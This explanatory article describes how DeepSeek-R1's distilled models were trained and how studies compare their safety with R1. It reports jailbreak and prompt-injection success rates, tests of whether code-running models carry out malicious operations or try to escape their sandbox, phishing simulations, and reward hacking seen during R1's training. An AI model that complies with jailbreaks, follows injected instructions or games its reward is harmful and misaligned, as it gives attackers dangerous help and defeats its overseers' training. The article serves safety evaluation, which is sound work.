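# Safety of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models compared with DeepSeek-R1

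## How DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models were trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with weights that anyone can download. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out its reasoning at length before it gives an answer. Together with R1, DeepSeek released six much smaller models, the R1-Distill series. It made them by training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family to reproduce outputs like R1's.

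The distilled models learned much of R1's skill. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepSeek report that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6%, and the smallest of the six scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Whether the small models also picked up R1's safety behavior is a separate question. Safety behavior here covers harmful compliance (giving substantive help with a request that a model should decline), resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse), deception, and reward hacking (scoring well on a test or training signal without doing the intended task). R1 and the six distilled models differ in many ways, so a gap in any of these behaviors has several possible causes, which the training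 record narrows down.

Below, R1 is the teacher and each of the six distilled models is a student. A trajectory is one complete recorded output, including the reasoning and the final answer.

### Chains of thought

An ordinary chat model starts its reply immediately after the user's prompt. A reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, enclosed between two markers, and then its reply (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). It generates both one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

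A chat model's first words, such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can", determine whether it refuses, while a reasoning model's refusal may be settled at any point in its chain of thought. Training that shapes the chain of thought can therefore affect whether the model refuses, even if nobody designed it to.

### Imitation and reward

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus but has not been trained as a chat assistant. Developers then train it to answer questions, mostly by two methods.

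In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example outputs. For a prompt $x$ and an example output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the example has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If training lifts the second probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the example is correct, honest or safe. The loss falls as the model copies it more closely, whatever it contains.

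In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek used a variant with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question the model produces a group of outputs, each output gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

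If a group of four answers to a math problem has one right answer (reward 1) and three wrong ones (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of the right answer and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean. To keep training stable, the algorithm clips the gain from moving an output's probability far in one update and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

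Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek used a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on generated text.

If a model in RL answers a request for weapon instructions and the scorer marks the answer down, the update makes that answer less likely. SFT doesn't correct a student that would answer the same request unless the training examples include a refusal of something similar.

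### The teacher's four stages

DeepSeek published its account of R1 twice, and the second version is much fuller. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added details on the training data and on safety after reviewers for the journal *Nature* asked for more information. The first version, from January 2025, has no figure for the amount of safety data, for example.

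DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It first applied RL directly to this model, with no SFT, to produce R1-Zero. The reward came from simple rules that checked the answer, against a known solution in mathematics or test cases in programming, and checked that the working was between the right markers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. R1 was meant to fix these problems while keeping the reasoning ability.

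R1's training began with a small round of SFT on thousands of "cold-start" examples. DeepSeek sampled several trajectories for each prompt from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, then rewrote them in a more natural style, and human annotators checked the results. The rewriting also changed the voice. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that this voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes it to engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

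The second stage was RL on problems with clear solutions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. It had no safety component.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting checkpoint to help build a set of about 800,000 samples. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these samples for two to three epochs (passes through the data). The fourth stage was a second round of RL, this time with prompts of every kind, which produced R1.

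DeepSeek calls the three intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Dev1 scored 23.2% after the cold start, Dev2 scored 30.4% after the first RL stage, Dev3 scored 33.2% after SFT on the 800,000 samples, and the finished R1 scored 34.4%. The last stage added only 1.2 points on this measure, but it was important for other reasons.

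### The final safety stage

R1's final safety training took place in the second RL stage, the only one that included a reward for safety. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. For general prompts, where no rule can determine what a good answer is, it used reward models, which are language models that output a score. One scored helpfulness and another scored safety. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and trained the safety model to tell the two apart. The RL prompts included 12,000 on harmlessness.

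The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary that the user reads, while the safety reward model scored the whole trajectory, including the chain of thought. Training therefore directly rewarded R1 for harmless reasoning as well as harmless answers.

The stage ran for 1,700 steps. Having seen reward hacking against its helpfulness model, DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards, which appear to include the safety reward, only in the last 400 steps. So R1's explicit safety training took up less than a quarter of one of its four training stages.

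On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scores 63.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to R1's safety training, after which the model tended to refuse certain queries, and says R1 would score over 70% without it. This is decent evidence that the safety training produced refusals, but weak evidence about how it affected R1's responses to dangerous requests, since the test consists of factual questions in Chinese and the refusals reduced the number R1 answered correctly.

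### What the 800,000 samples contain

DeepSeek trained the distilled models on the dataset from R1's third training stage, so the contents of that dataset matter for both R1 and the distilled models. The counts and average lengths in this table come from DeepSeek, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens per sample | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
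| Math | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | | 5,355 | |

General conversation makes up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens (last column). This difference matters because SFT works token by token, but how much it matters depends on whether DeepSeek averaged the loss over tokens or over samples, which it does not specify. Either way, the distilled models spent most of their training on mathematics and code.

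The set came from two sources. DeepSeek produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples by rejection sampling. The checkpoint from the first RL stage generated several trajectories for each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters test for correctness and legibility but not for safety.

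For the remaining 200,000 or so examples, DeepSeek reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data on writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself), and added some software engineering data. For some tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, but it left this out for simple greetings. The distilled models therefore learned to handle ordinary conversation largely from DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that doesn't produce long chains of thought of its own.

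The table has no row for harmful requests or refusals. The general samples may well include some, since DeepSeek-V3 was a finished chat model whose SFT data served many purposes, but the published account doesn't give enough detail to count them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the sentence announcing the data's release has "xxx" where the address should be.

### Which model the students imitate

The reasoning samples used to train the students came from the checkpoint after the first RL stage, the one that became Dev2, according to the data appendix in *DeepSeek-R1*. But people usually describe the students as distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek does too. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the 800,000 samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1" in an appendix on distillation, and DeepSeek's model card uses almost the same phrase.

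The second description is very probably correct. The appendix on distillation refers to the appendix on data for details, so both describe the same set. The finished R1 could not have written that set, because DeepSeek made R1 by training on it. The first description could be literally true only if DeepSeek had used the finished R1 to generate a second set of the same size, and DeepSeek mentions no such set. In the phrase "Generated with DeepSeek-R1", the name seems to refer to the R1 project as a whole.

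For mathematics and code the shorthand is harmless, since the later stages added only a few points. For safety it misleads. The students learned to reason from a predecessor of R1 that had never met the safety reward model, and they copied chains of thought that no one had scored for harmfulness. They then had no safety stage of their own. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who studied two of the six, likewise note that the teacher's safety RL has no documented equivalent for the distilled models. DeepSeek left out RL of any kind, even though it expected RL to improve the students substantially. Its stated aim was to demonstrate distillation, and it left further RL to other researchers. (Its one large RL run on Qwen2.5-32B was a separate experiment.)

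A distilled model that complies with more harmful requests than R1 has therefore not necessarily lost anything in distillation, because the reasoning samples never contained the behavior that R1 acquired in its last 400 training steps. The closest counterpart to the distilled models in DeepSeek's pipeline is Dev3, which is DeepSeek-V3-Base after SFT on the same 800,000 samples and before the final safety stage. Testing Dev3 would show how much of R1's safety came from that stage, but DeepSeek did not release it.

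### The six starting checkpoints

A student's starting checkpoint is the model it was fine-tuned from. The six checkpoints differ, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists each with its initial learning rate, which sets how large the first updates are.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Kind of checkpoint | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base, specialized in math | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
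| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base, specialized in math | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct (chat-trained) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Five of the six distilled models started from base models without chat training, so they had no refusal training for distillation to erase. Only the 70B model started from an instruct model, which Meta had already trained to converse and follow instructions. DeepSeek chose Llama 3.3 for its slightly better reasoning and did not mention safety as a reason. The 70B model also had the lowest learning rate, a fifth of the smallest model's, so fine-tuning may have disturbed its earlier training less. This is a guess based on the training settings, and the 70B model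 also differs from the others in size and family.

Each of the five base models has an instruct version, a chat-trained release of the same family and size, that is easily mistaken for the starting checkpoint. NVIDIA's card for the distilled 8B model lists the base model as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, but DeepSeek's own table lists Llama-3.1-8B, and the license note on DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* page lists "Llama3.1-8B-Base". Anyone who measures the effect of distillation by comparing the distilled model with the instruct model will wrongly conclude that distillation removed refusals the distilled model never had.

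In May 2025 DeepSeek also distilled R1-0528, an updated version of R1, into Qwen3-8B. That model is not one of the six because it had a different teacher and starting checkpoint.

### Differences between teacher and student

Any measured gap between R1 and a student could come from one or more of these:

- Training objective. R1 had SFT and then RL on its own outputs. The students had only SFT, on text that other models wrote.
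- Data. R1 and the students share the 800,000 samples, which is easy to forget. R1 then went on to the prompts of the second RL stage, and the students did not.
- The final safety stage. R1 had one. Whatever caution a student shows has to come from the samples or from its starting checkpoint.
- Base model. R1 grew out of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the students out of Qwen and Llama models with other pre-training data, two of them specialized in mathematics and one already chat-trained.
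- Size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest student and about 450 times as many as the smallest.
- Architecture. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. The students are dense and use all their parameters on every token, so the 70B student does its computation with nearly twice as many active parameters as its teacher.

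## Choosing baselines and scoring the responses

An evaluator first has to decide which models to compare, how to run them and what to count as a safe response. Any of these choices can change a safety score by ten points or more, and some gaps between R1 and its distilled models are smaller than that.

### What each baseline measures

The obvious baseline for a distilled model is its teacher, R1. Comparing the two measures how much safety a user gains or loses by running the distilled model instead of R1. The comparison can't show what causes a gap, because the two models differ in many ways.

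To measure the effect of distillation, the evaluator needs to compare each student with the checkpoint it started from. The two share their pre-training, size and architecture, and differ only in DeepSeek's fine-tuning. This comparison works well for the 70B student, which started from a chat model. It is harder for the other five, which started from base models that aren't trained to answer questions. A base model may continue a harmful request with more questions or a fragment of a forum post, and a judge may mark this as safe even though the model didn't refuse.

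The instruct sibling is easier to test, but using it as a student's baseline changes the comparison to one between two ways of finishing a pre-trained model, DeepSeek's distillation and Alibaba's or Meta's chat training. That comparison is useful to someone deciding which of the two models to download.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 70B distilled model alongside R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the checkpoint from which the distilled model was trained. Their tests included AIR-Bench, with 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, and a set of 377 requests for help with cyberattacks. The table gives safety rates, the share of prompts that received a safe response.

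| Model | Role | AIR-Bench | Cyberattack requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Student | 46.0% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Teacher | 51.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Starting checkpoint | 52.9% | 27.1% |

On the cyberattack requests, the distilled model was 15 points safer than R1 but 5 points less safe than the model it started from. An evaluator who had tested only R1 and the distilled model might have concluded that distillation had improved safety.

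*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same distilled model with two Llama models by having GPT-4o pick the safer of two responses. GPT-4o picked the distilled model's response in 76.6% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, a base model. In comparisons with the checkpoint the distilled model was actually trained from, GPT-4o picked the distilled model's response 32.3% of the time and the checkpoint's 45.7%.

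### A common error

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), from the telecom company China Unicom, set out to measure the safety of all six students before and after distillation in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They name instruct models as the bases of all six, but DeepSeek's table lists plain base models for five.

For those five, the "before" score therefore belongs to a model that DeepSeek didn't start from, and only the 70B pair compares a model before and after distillation. The largest drop the team reports, 9.76 points for the 14B student, is measured from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so it isn't evidence that distillation erased safety training. Nor are the gains for two of the smaller students evidence that the distillation data improved safety, although the team attributes them to that data.

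The scores are still useful for comparing the students with their instruct siblings. Measuring the effect of distillation on the five would require finding a prompt format that gets the base checkpoints to answer, or fine-tuning the same checkpoints on different data and comparing the results.

### Checking which model a study tested

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini and to a model they call DeepSeek-R1. They counted 151 unsafe responses from the DeepSeek model (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%), and concluded that R1 is much less safe.

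The paper's abstract specifies "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)", but R1 has no 70B version. According to the methods section, the team couldn't fit anything larger on its hardware and ran the 70B model through Ollama, a program for running open models locally. Ollama uses the label "deepseek-r1:70b" for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so the headline result about R1 is actually about a distilled model.

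The model was probably also a compressed copy of the one DeepSeek released. Ollama's 70B download is 43 GB, or about five bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, and the team's graphics card had 48 GB of memory. Compression may change a model's safety behavior.

The models behind Ollama's labels have also changed. On an older Ollama page, *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16*, "deepseek-r1:8b" referred to the Llama 8B student. That label and the plain "deepseek-r1" now both refer to R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is not one of the six students. Two studies that both report testing "deepseek-r1:8b" may therefore have tested different models.

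### Filters

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety check that DeepSeek's official service adds to R1. The service matches each user query against a list of risky keywords, sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety standards, and withdraws the response if V3 detects a violation.

This filter raises R1's score on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 35.0% to 89.3%, where higher is safer. DeepSeek counted every refusal by the filter as a safe response. For each of five other standard benchmarks, which cover subjects such as social bias, self-harm and fraud, DeepSeek gives R1 a single score. These scores are between 94.8% and 97.5%. The average over all six benchmarks falls from 95.0% to 85.9% without the filter, and HarmBench accounts for the whole drop.

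DeepSeek attributes much of R1's weakness on HarmBench to copyright, since R1 writes out song lyrics on request. Reproducing a Louis Armstrong song is a different kind of failure from explaining how to make a weapon. But copyright can't explain all of the 65 points R1 lost. Only about a quarter of HarmBench's text prompts concern it, so even if R1 failed every one, they would account for about 25 points.

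A downloaded distilled model comes without the filter that DeepSeek's service uses. If an evaluator tested R1 through that service and a distilled model on a local machine, the filter alone could add more than 50 points to the gap on HarmBench, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute that difference to the distilled model. To compare them fairly, the evaluator would run both models without a filter or both with the same one.

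Arrieta and colleagues had this problem with o3-mini. OpenAI's system blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. Of the 695 that got through, 15 (2.2%) received unsafe responses. The distilled model received all 1,260 prompts, so the tenfold difference is between a model without a filter and a model with one.

### Sampling settings and output limits

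Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable one. According to NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page, DeepSeek recommends running the R1 series at a temperature of 0.6 without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and averaging the results of several runs. DeepSeek avoids 0 in its own capability tests because the models then repeat themselves more and their scores vary more between checkpoints.

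Safety evaluators have used a range of temperatures. Arrieta and colleagues kept Ollama's default of 0.8 because they expected most users to do the same. In their tests with random sampling, Jiang and colleagues used each model's default, which was 0.6 for the distilled models and 1 for R1, so differences between those scores could come from the temperature as well as the model. They also found that higher temperatures made the distilled models less safe. The share of prompts on which the 7B distilled model gave only safe responses fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

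The safety score also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated responses. At a temperature of 0.6, 60.0% of the 70B student's responses were safe on a 60-prompt subset of StrongREJECT, a set of requests that violate usage policies, but all five responses were safe for only 33.3% of the prompts. This stricter measure is closer to what a persistent attacker would face, while the average describes typical use.

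The prompt format can matter more than any of this. Jiang and colleagues made the 7B student skip its reasoning by starting each response with an empty chain of thought, and its safety rate on the full StrongREJECT set rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Testing software that inserts one by default would make a student look almost perfectly safe.

A reasoning model can reach its output limit before it gives an answer, and a judge may mark the unfinished response as safe. DeepSeek allows 32,768 tokens in its own tests, while Arrieta and colleagues allowed 2,048. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, so a low limit is likely to cut off unsafe responses more often. The evaluator should count cut-off responses separately.

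### Choosing a judge

Most studies use another language model to decide whether each response is safe. Jiang and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels. They collected 360 responses from six reasoning models, including two distilled models, and dropped 88 that the human labelers weren't sure about.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" | 70.2% |
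| OpenAI's moderation tool | 80.5% |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 88.2% |

Even the best judge was wrong on about one response in eight, and these were the easier cases.

Judge errors usually shrink a gap. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $a$ of unsafe responses and correctly passes a share $b$ of safe ones. A model whose true unsafe rate is $p$ then gets a measured rate of

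$$q = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)$$

and for two models

$$q_1 - q_2 = (a+b-1)(p_1-p_2).$$

If Llama Guard is right 88.2% of the time on both kinds of response, the factor $a+b-1$ is 0.76, so a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 23 points. With phrase matching, the factor is 0.40 and the same gap would be measured as 12 points.

This assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models. If the judge scores long responses inaccurately and one model writes more of them, the scores can also show a gap between the models that doesn't exist.

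Scores from different judges are hard to compare. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests safety training on R1-Distill models, and its results differ by around 10% between a GPT-4o-mini judge and a DeepSeek judge. DeepSeek found HarmBench's usual judge, based on the small model Llama-2-13B, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. DeepSeek's HarmBench scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from the original judge.

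Manual checks help, but they often correct only one type of error. Arrieta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge and then reviewed every response it had marked unsafe or unknown, but not the student's 1,096 responses it had marked safe. Their review removed false alarms but did not catch any unsafe responses that GPT-3.5 had missed, so the student's true unsafe rate by their standard is probably somewhat above 12%.

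### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

A distilled model can write out harmful instructions in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model lists ways to break into the United Nations' networks, notes that this is illegal, then apologizes and says it can't help. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, so refusing in the answer doesn't keep the harmful instructions from the user.

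Jiang and colleagues scored the chain of thought and the final answer separately for R1 and all six distilled models. On StrongREJECT, 63.5% of the final answers were safe, but only 41.1% of the responses were safe in both parts. Similarly, DeepSeek's unfiltered HarmBench score for R1 rises from 35.0% to 58.0% when the chain of thought is hidden.

Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer may change the gap between teacher and student much less than it changes each model's score. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Zhou and colleagues found that R1 gave safe answers 33.2% of the time and the 70B student 28.7% of the time. Their reasoning was safe 18.9% and 15.3% of the time. Both scores fell by 13 to 14 points, but the gap only narrowed from 4.5 to 3.6 points. Scoring the two models in a comparison by different rules can bias the result. An instruct model has no separate chain of thought, so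 comparing its answers with a student's full output puts the student at a disadvantage.

### Refusals, safe help and harmful help

A plain safety rate counts refusals as safe, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. DeepSeek's in-house test, which has 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, instead sorts responses into unsafe, safe and rejected. A safe response engages with the question and warns of the risks. Adding a filter cut R1's unsafe responses from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised its rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%, an increase that a plain safety rate would not show.

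Evaluators can also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, Zhou and colleagues found that R1 fully complied with 96.0% and the 70B student with 94.8%, a difference of three prompts. Neither result suggests that the model's safety score comes from refusing indiscriminately. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information.

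Unsafe responses also differ in how much they would help an attacker. Zhou and colleagues had models carry on a phishing conversation with a simulated victim. Both R1 and the student attacked in all 200 trials, so a safety rate would show no gap between them. But when a model graded their skill at social engineering on a scale from 0 to 5, R1 scored 2.89 and the student 1.96. An evaluator who doesn't score compliance and skill separately may mistake a lack of skill for caution, particularly in small students.

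### How much a percentage can vary by chance

A test uses a sample of all the prompts it might have used, so its result comes with a margin of error. For a measured proportion $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The 70B student's 22.3% on 377 cyberattack requests becomes 22.3% ± 4.2 points.

This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm against R1 on 50 prompts sampled from HarmBench. It succeeded on all 50, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The formula gives a margin of zero, as if 50 prompts had settled the matter. An exact interval instead finds the lowest true rate $p$ at which 50 successes in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

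$$p^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929.$$

Cisco's result is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 93%, and even at that rate R1 would be very vulnerable to this attack.

Cisco's test still can't help compare R1 with its distilled models. Cisco didn't report testing any of them, and R1's failure rate was already near 100%, so a distilled model would have almost no room to do worse. Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's training methods, including distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. But R1 was the model that the others were distilled from, and the test had no baseline that could isolate the effect of a training method.

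For a comparison, the interval that matters is the one around the gap:

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

On the cyberattack requests, the student's 15-point advantage over R1 has a margin of error of about 5 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 5-point deficit against its starting checkpoint has a margin of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, so the 7-point deficit there has a margin of only about 2 points. With 50 prompts per model and scores near 50%, two models would have to differ by about 20 points before the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

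These margins treat the two sets of responses as independent. Since both models answer the same prompts, an evaluator with the individual results can compare them prompt by prompt, which usually gives a narrower interval. Sampling five responses to each of 60 prompts doesn't give 300 independent results, because a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge.

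### A short checklist

- Record the model's full name, the exact file and any compression. A label such as "deepseek-r1:8b" is not enough.
- Use R1 to measure the overall gap and the starting checkpoint to measure the effect of distillation. Don't present an instruct sibling as the "before" model.
- Run every model without a filter, or put all of them behind the same one.
- Match the temperature and prompt format, allow enough tokens for an answer, and count cut-off responses separately.
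- Use one judge throughout, and check a sample of its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts by hand for each model.
- Score answers and reasoning separately, and report refusals, safe help and harmful help as different outcomes.
- Include harmless prompts to catch over-refusal.
- Give an interval for the gap as well as for each score.

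## Harmful requests, asked plainly and under jailbreak

When someone asks plainly for something harmful, R1 usually gives a safe response more often than its distilled models do. Requests for help with cyberattacks are an exception. Under jailbreak prompts, R1 loses most of its lead over the larger distilled models.

Three studies ran R1 and at least one of its distilled models on the same prompts, so they are the best evidence on how the models' safety compares. Others tested either R1 or its distilled models, but not both.

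### R1 and the 70B student

Zhou and colleagues tested R1 and the 70B distilled model, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used AIR-Bench, the cyberattack requests, 810 jailbreak prompts, and 251 cases of prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a model's input are meant to override the ones it should follow. Another 500 prompts tested whether a model that can run code would carry out malicious operations or try to break out of its restricted environment. The figures below come from the February 2025 version of their paper.

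| Test | Measure | 70B student | R1 | Student's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Safety rate | 46.0% | 51.6% | −5.6 ± 1.8 |
| Cyberattack requests | Safety rate | 22.3% | 7.4% | +14.9 ± 5.0 |
| Code interpreter | Safety rate | 43.2% | 49.6% | −6.4 ± 6.2 |
| Phishing conversations | Safety rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | ASR | 74.6% | 73.9% | −0.6 ± 4.3 |
| Prompt injection | ASR | 39.0% | 40.2% | +1.2 ± 8.6 |

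The last column is in percentage points, calculated from unrounded rates, with a 95% margin of error. A plus sign means the student was safer.

Only two of these gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce. R1 was somewhat safer on AIR-Bench, which covers the widest range of harms, and the student was much safer on cyberattack requests. The code interpreter gap just exceeds its margin of error, and with six comparisons in the table, one result that close to the margin could easily be due to chance.

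Zhou and colleagues report the jailbreak result twice, and the two versions disagree. Attack success rates of 74.6% for the student and 73.9% for R1 imply that about 25% and 26% of the models' responses were safe. But where the paper compares answers with reasoning, it gives safe-answer rates of 28.7% and 33.2% on what appears to be the same set. It doesn't explain the discrepancy. The gap is 0.6 points in the first version and 4.5 in the second, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Neither is good evidence of a difference between the models, although R1's safe rate is slightly higher in both.

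Both models were far less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini, which gave safe responses to 70.1% of the AIR-Bench prompts and 80.9% of the cyberattack requests. Some of that lead may come from OpenAI's filters. But on cyberattack requests, even the safer of the two DeepSeek models trailed o3-mini by almost 60 percentage points, so choosing between R1 and its distilled model affects safety there much less than choosing o3-mini over either.

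### The 70B student and the model it came from

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the distilled model did worse than its starting checkpoint, Llama 3.3, in all their safety tests. Their jailbreak result contradicts this. Jailbreaks succeeded less often on the distilled model (74.6%) than on Llama 3.3 (82.1%), a gap of 7.5 points (±4.0).

They also tested DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that shares R1's base model. The table puts each reasoning model next to its ordinary chat counterpart.

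| Test | Llama 3.3 | 70B student | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (safety rate) | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Cyberattack requests (safety rate) | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter (safety rate) | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations (safety rate) | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts (ASR) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% |
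| Prompt injection (ASR) | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% |

Fine-tuning reduced the student's safety most on the code interpreter test, by 27 points, plus or minus about 6. Prompt injection succeeded 14 points more often on the student, plus or minus 8. All of that increase came from direct injection, where the user supplies the conflicting instruction, and the success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.7%. Indirect injection, where the instruction is in other material the model has to process, succeeded 58.2% of the time on both models. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 held back in 8 of 200 conversations and the student in none.

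Distillation made the model less safe on average in AIR-Bench and in most tests, but not for every kind of harm. On AIR-Bench, Llama 3.3 was more than 20 points safer than its distilled version in categories such as security risks and "operational misuses", but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity.

R1 differs from V3 much as the student differs from Llama 3.3. Each reasoning model was about 30 points less safe than its counterpart with a code interpreter, somewhat less safe on cyberattack requests, and more open to prompt injection, but 7 to 11 points better at resisting jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain these shared differences, since only R1 had it. The 800,000 training samples the two models share and their lengthy reasoning before answering are likelier explanations. This evidence is suggestive at most, because V3 is R1's sibling, not its starting checkpoint.

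The AIR-Bench results don't follow this pattern. R1 was 13 points safer than V3, while the distilled model was 7 points less safe than Llama 3.3. R1's final safety stage, which the distilled model lacked, could explain the difference, but Zhou and colleagues could not test this.

The table also suggests that R1 did so badly on cyberattack requests because V3 was already weak on them and adding long reasoning made it weaker. Llama 3.3 was 12.5 points safer than V3, which accounts for most of the 14.9-point gap between the student and R1. Each reasoning model scored 5 to 7 points below its chat counterpart. The student's advantage on this test probably comes mostly from Meta's work on Llama rather than from the distillation.

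### Unsafe reasoning and useful answers

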